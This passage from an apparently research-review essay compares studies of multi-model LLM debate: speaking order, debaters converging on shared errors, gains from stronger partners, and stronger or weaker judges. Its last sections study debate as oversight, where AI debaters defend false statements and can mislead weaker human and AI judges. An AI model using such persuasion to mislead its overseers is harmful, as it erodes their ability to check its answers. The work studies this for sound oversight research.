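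The effect of speaking order is harder to assess because the weaker model went first in both mismatched pairs. Both models had already answered independently, so the weaker model was the first to face an opposing argument and the first with a chance to concede. If it did, the debate ended before the stronger model had to respond. If each model had a 50 percent chance of conceding on each turn, the one that went first would give way in about 66 percent of six-round debates and the other in about 33 percent. Some of the stronger models' dominance may therefore come from speaking second.

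Xiong and colleagues reversed the order only for fair pairs:

| Pair | Dataset | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 83.74% | 82.52% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 84.60% | 84.44% |
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 | e-CARE | 81.95% | 81.81% |
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 | PIQA | 82.70% | 81.34% |

(Their order comparison lists the first figure as 84.74, which conflicts with the paper's main results.) They conclude that order matters little, because every reversed debate still beat the better model alone. But the margins were smaller. On e-CARE, the debate between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 beat the better of the two by 1.0 point, down from 2.2. On PIQA, the debate between the two ChatGPT versions won by about half a point, down from 1.9.

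The newer experiment by Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect: the strong model won 21 percentage points more of its disputes when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In these debates, only the first speaker answers independently. Every other model reads at least one answer before giving its own, so the first speaker can influence the others' starting positions. FORD removed that advantage by collecting all the first answers separately, so the larger effect doesn't show that FORD's speaking order held the stronger model back.

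Xu and colleagues cite a contrary result from Zhang and colleagues in 2026. When models first answered independently, viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence. FORD is closer to this arrangement, since the weaker model began the debate by reading its own argument and then the stronger model's. This order may have helped the stronger model, but only reversing it in the mismatched debates would show whether it did.

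### Disputes that end in shared error

Models of unequal strength often settle a dispute by agreeing on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects. Qwen-3 was the weakest in every subject. In law, for example, it scored 39.4 percent when answering alone, compared with 60.5 for Claude and 63.9 for DeepSeek.

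The three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. After three rounds of discussion, they were unanimously wrong on 469 of those, or 23.9 percent. The rate ranged from 12.1 percent in mathematics to 34.8 percent in law. Debate still raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.6 to 80.0 percent in engineering and from 60.8 to 66.7 percent in law.

Not all 469 errors involved a harmful flip. The questions had ten options, so all three models could start with different wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often at least one model started with the right answer. On the 2,195 questions where the models agreed from the start, only about 5 percent ended in unanimous error. Disputed questions are presumably harder, so the debates may not have caused the difference.

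## When a stronger partner or judge helps

### Why debate needs a lean towards the truth

In a debate, some models correct errors while others give up right answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which these two effects cancel exactly. Each debater puts some weight on every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, each debater adds one unit of weight to an answer for every debater, including itself, that gave that answer.

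Suppose three debaters face a two-option question, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each is then right 60 percent of the time. After one round, the total weight is 8, and the result depends on how many of the three answered correctly:

| Right answers in the round | Probability | Each debater's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
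| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The new chances, weighted by their probabilities, average 60 percent, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one. Choi and colleagues prove that a debater's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the debaters whose answers it receives are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is.

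Voting still helps in this example. A majority vote on the first answers is right 64.8 percent of the time. This falls to 64.2 percent after one round of debate because the debaters now tend to make the same mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also tested voting against debate, using five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 percent alone, 76.9 percent by vote and 73.8 percent in the best of nine debate set-ups. Much of the gap between voting and debate came from arithmetic. On CommonsenseQA, the benchmark closest to FORD's material, Qwen's best debates beat its vote by 2.7 points, but the best debates of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 2.3 points below that model's vote.

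The theorem's condition fails when the debaters are unequal. For example, a strong debater with weights of 9 and 1 is right 90 percent of the time, and a weak one with weights of 6 and 4 is right 60 percent of the time. After one round, their expected chances of being right are 87.5 and 62.5 percent. The weak debater gains the 2.5 percentage points that the strong one loses, so their average stays at 75 percent.

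In FORD, debates between ChatGPT and LLaMA fit this pattern, since they were about as accurate as picking one of the two models' first answers at random. Debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 were more accurate than a random pick, so the models must have switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

Debates could lean toward right answers because sound arguments are easier to check than unsound ones, or because debaters hold on to right answers more firmly. Choi and colleagues imposed the second condition by never letting a Qwen copy abandon a right answer once it had given one. After five rounds, the average rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent, but this method requires knowing the right answers in advance. Two methods that instead favoured the previous round's majority answer reached 75.2 and 75.8 percent, still below the simple vote.

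### What a weaker model gains

A more accurate partner can also move a debate toward the right answer, since its own answers are right more often. Nilayam and colleagues measured how much this helps, using panels with two copies of one model, the receiver, and one copy of another, the partner. All three answered alone, then revised their answers over four rounds after reading each other's full responses. For comparison, panels made up only of receivers were used to measure how much the receivers improved by debating copies of themselves.

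The partner's advantage, Γ, is its solo accuracy minus the receiver's, or zero if the partner is less accurate. Reception, ρ, is the probability that a receiver that began wrong is right after the first exchange, given that the partner began right. The receiver's gain is its improvement in that exchange beyond the improvement in the all-receiver panel. Nilayam and colleagues found that

gain ≈ κ × Γ × ρ

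where κ is a constant that they estimated at about 1.09 from nine pairings of models on mathematics problems. (Their fitted line also adds roughly 0.6 points.)

They then tested the formula on 262 hard competition problems, using two new pairings with the same receiver, Qwen-7B. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 300 questions that each required combining several facts. In that experiment, Gemma-3-12B was the receiver and the less accurate Qwen-7B was its partner.

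| Receiver | Partner | Difference in accuracy | Reception | Gain after first exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Gemma-3-12B | +9.1 points | 62.2% | +7.89 points |
| Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | +21.5 points | 60.4% | +16.92 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −10.78 points | 62.5% | +1.17 points |

Based on how Qwen received Gemma's answers, the formula predicted a gain of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS, and the actual gain was 16.9. Based on how Qwen received GPT-OSS's answers, it predicted a gain of 6.6 points with Gemma, and the actual gain was 7.9. Qwen accepted right answers at about the same rate from both partners, but the better partner gave more of them.

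In the last row, the reception rate was just as high, but Gemma gained almost nothing. Compared with the all-Gemma panel, the rate at which wrong answers became right rose by 9.67 points, but the rate at which right answers became wrong rose by 9.25 points, nearly cancelling the gain. A model with a high reception rate may therefore be easy to persuade rather than good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

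Nilayam and colleagues caution that the formula partly follows from its definitions. Suppose the partner gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the receiver gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. The partner can then correct exactly 20 answers, which is also its advantage in points. If reception is 60 percent, the receiver gains 12 points almost by arithmetic. The formula can fail only to the extent that the receiver gets questions right that its partner gets wrong, gives up right answers, or changes answers unprompted.

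The evidence for including reception is also weaker than it appears, because it depends almost entirely on one pairing of very small models, tested once on 100 questions. Across all nine original pairings, advantage times reception explained 99.5 percent of the variation in gains, while advantage alone explained 77.6 percent. Without the small-model pairing, the figures are 99.5 and 99.3 percent. In that pairing, the partner was 23.3 points more accurate, but reception was only 17.9 percent and the receiver gained 5 points.

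The formula roughly fits FORD as well. ChatGPT was 14.6 points more accurate than LLaMA on e-CARE, and LLaMA accepted about 58 percent of the right answers ChatGPT offered in their disputes. Multiplying the two gives 8.4 points, and the pair scored 7.9 points higher than LLaMA alone. However, FORD had no all-LLaMA debates, so any gain from debate itself could not be subtracted.

All these gains depend on a partner that is set up to find the right answer. When Nilayam and colleagues told the partner to defend a wrong answer, the mixed panels did worse on average than the panels made up only of receivers.

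### Can a group beat its best member?

A weaker model can improve a lot with a stronger partner even when the group does no better than the stronger model alone. After four rounds with GPT-OSS, the Qwen receivers' accuracy rose from 58.7 to 79.2 percent, but GPT-OSS alone scored 80.2 percent.

Nilayam and colleagues found that no panel beat its most influential member. They compared the majority's score in each of five panels with the partner's best score in the same panel, which is a demanding comparison because the partner can also learn from the discussion. Three of the five majorities did beat the partner's best score when it debated copies of itself, two of them by less than a point. The third did so by 6.8 points, but the partner in that panel, GPT-4.1, was the less accurate model. Against the more accurate one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the margin was about a point. At least one member had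 the right answer 4.7 to 23 points more often than the majority did, so the panels were discarding right answers they already had.

Pappu and colleagues' results look very different depending on the comparison. Their teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | At least one member right |
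|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The shortfall of 6.3 to 41.1 percent, which compares the second column of scores with the last, is measured against a perfect selector that always picks the right answer if any member has it. The same teams trailed the best single model by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks, but by 10.5 points on MATH-500. They also beat the vote on every benchmark. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

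Those teams did not know who the expert was. When Pappu and colleagues named the expert for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks but still fell short of the perfect selector. Nobody could give this hint in practice, because the researchers chose the expert by checking which members had the right answer.

The evidence that teams compromise comes from a different set of tasks, with the older models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and only one member had information from NASA's experts. Even when teams knew who that member was, their average error was 25.4, compared with 14.8 for the informed member alone. Teams in which all four members had the information had an error of 16.2, so discussion alone doesn't account for the gap. The more often uninformed members proposed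 a middle position, the further the team fell behind its informed member.

e-CARE questions have only two options, so ChatGPT could not have chosen an answer between its own and LLaMA's, as a model can with a ranking. This kind of compromise therefore can't explain ChatGPT's losses on e-CARE.

The teams of Xu and colleagues did beat their stronger member on average, in both speaking orders. But the averages combine two quite different cases:

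| Stronger model | Alone | Team, stronger model last | Team, stronger model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 71.2% | 74.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the gain. Gemini 3 Flash gained about two points when it went first and lost almost a point when it went last. The weaker partners scored only 36 to 44 percent alone, so I suspect much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement came from having several turns to revise its answer.

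### Which comparison to use

Whether a debate appears to help depends on the baseline. On PIQA, a debate between ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than ChatGPT alone, almost 5 points higher than the average of the two models' solo scores, and 2.5 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

Comparing the group with the weaker model alone shows whether that model benefits from help, and is the right comparison for someone who can run only the weaker model at scale and consult the stronger one occasionally. Comparing the group with a vote on the first answers, as Wynn and colleagues did, separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. For someone who knows which model is stronger and can use it freely, the relevant comparison is with that model alone, preferably given as much computation as the debate uses.

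Debate takes a lot of computation. Where the partner was more accurate, the panels run by Nilayam and colleagues used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as asking the partner once, with a median of 62. Each panel made 15 calls, and the later ones included the other members' full answers. Even when the researchers picked each panel's best round afterwards, its majority answer was more accurate than the partner's single answer in only three of nine pairings. They did not test whether using the same number of tokens for repeated answers from the partner would have worked better. FORD's debates used fewer tokens because they covered only disputed questions and stopped when a model conceded.

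The task also matters, because a weaker model can sometimes check the steps of a mathematics solution but has much less to verify in an argument about which everyday event is more plausible. Debate with weaker partners seems most promising when the stronger model still makes many mistakes and the partners can recognise them.

### A stronger judge

A stronger model can also stay out of the debate and judge it. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of FORD's final step in the debates between ChatGPT and Davinci-003. They told GPT-4 to summarise each debate and draw a conclusion only from that debate. Average accuracy over the seven datasets rose from 81.63 to 82.29 percent. Accuracy rose on every dataset, with gains ranging from 0.08 points on StrategyQA to 1.31 on CommonsenseQA.

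GPT-4 was more accurate when it answered the questions itself than when it judged the debates. Alone, it scored 85.96 percent on e-CARE and 95.21 percent on PIQA, compared with 83.88 and 85.15 percent as a judge. Part of the reason is that FORD doesn't debate questions the models both get wrong from the start, so even a perfect judge of the disputed questions would have scored only about 89 percent on PIQA.

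The debaters had also settled nearly all their disputes before GPT-4 saw them. To improve on the result, GPT-4 had to overrule an agreement based on a transcript in which one side had conceded. Its low score on PIQA suggests that it mostly followed the transcript and made little use of its own knowledge.

### A weaker judge

Overseeing advanced AI requires the opposite arrangement, in which a weaker judge decides between stronger debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had to defend one statement for three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

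The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still only a little above the 50 percent they would have got by guessing. In a comparison condition, a single copy of Claude argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that condition went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

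The results for AI judges varied widely:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a very small model, went from fairly accurate to slightly worse than guessing. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, though, because debate helped some judges in another condition. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a general belief that was true half the time and false half the time, debate significantly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 percent.

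Carro and colleagues point out that most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so debate had little to add. The larger judges were also not much weaker than the debaters. Khan and colleagues, whose judges had not read the story under discussion, did find that debate helped AI judges. Debate may be most useful when the debaters can give the judge information it lacks.

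Adding more judges brought back the problem of conformity. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven judges discuss their verdicts after the debate, again with assigned beliefs. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up the right side (the one consistent with the assigned beliefs) 16.5 percent of the time and the wrong side 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up the right side 11.1 percent of the time and the wrong side 27.8 percent.

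FORD can't show how well a weaker judge would do. Its only judge was stronger than the debaters, and its debaters could concede, so a judge would often have seen two models agreeing on a wrong answer. Its closest evidence is how ChatGPT responded to GPT-4's arguments on e-CARE. In their disputes, ChatGPT gave way about 94 percent of the time when GPT-4 was right and about 88 percent when GPT-4 was wrong, so it could barely tell the two apart. But ChatGPT was defending its own answer, and it didn't have another model as strong as GPT-4 to point out GPT-4's mistakes, as a weaker judge is supposed to have in a debate.
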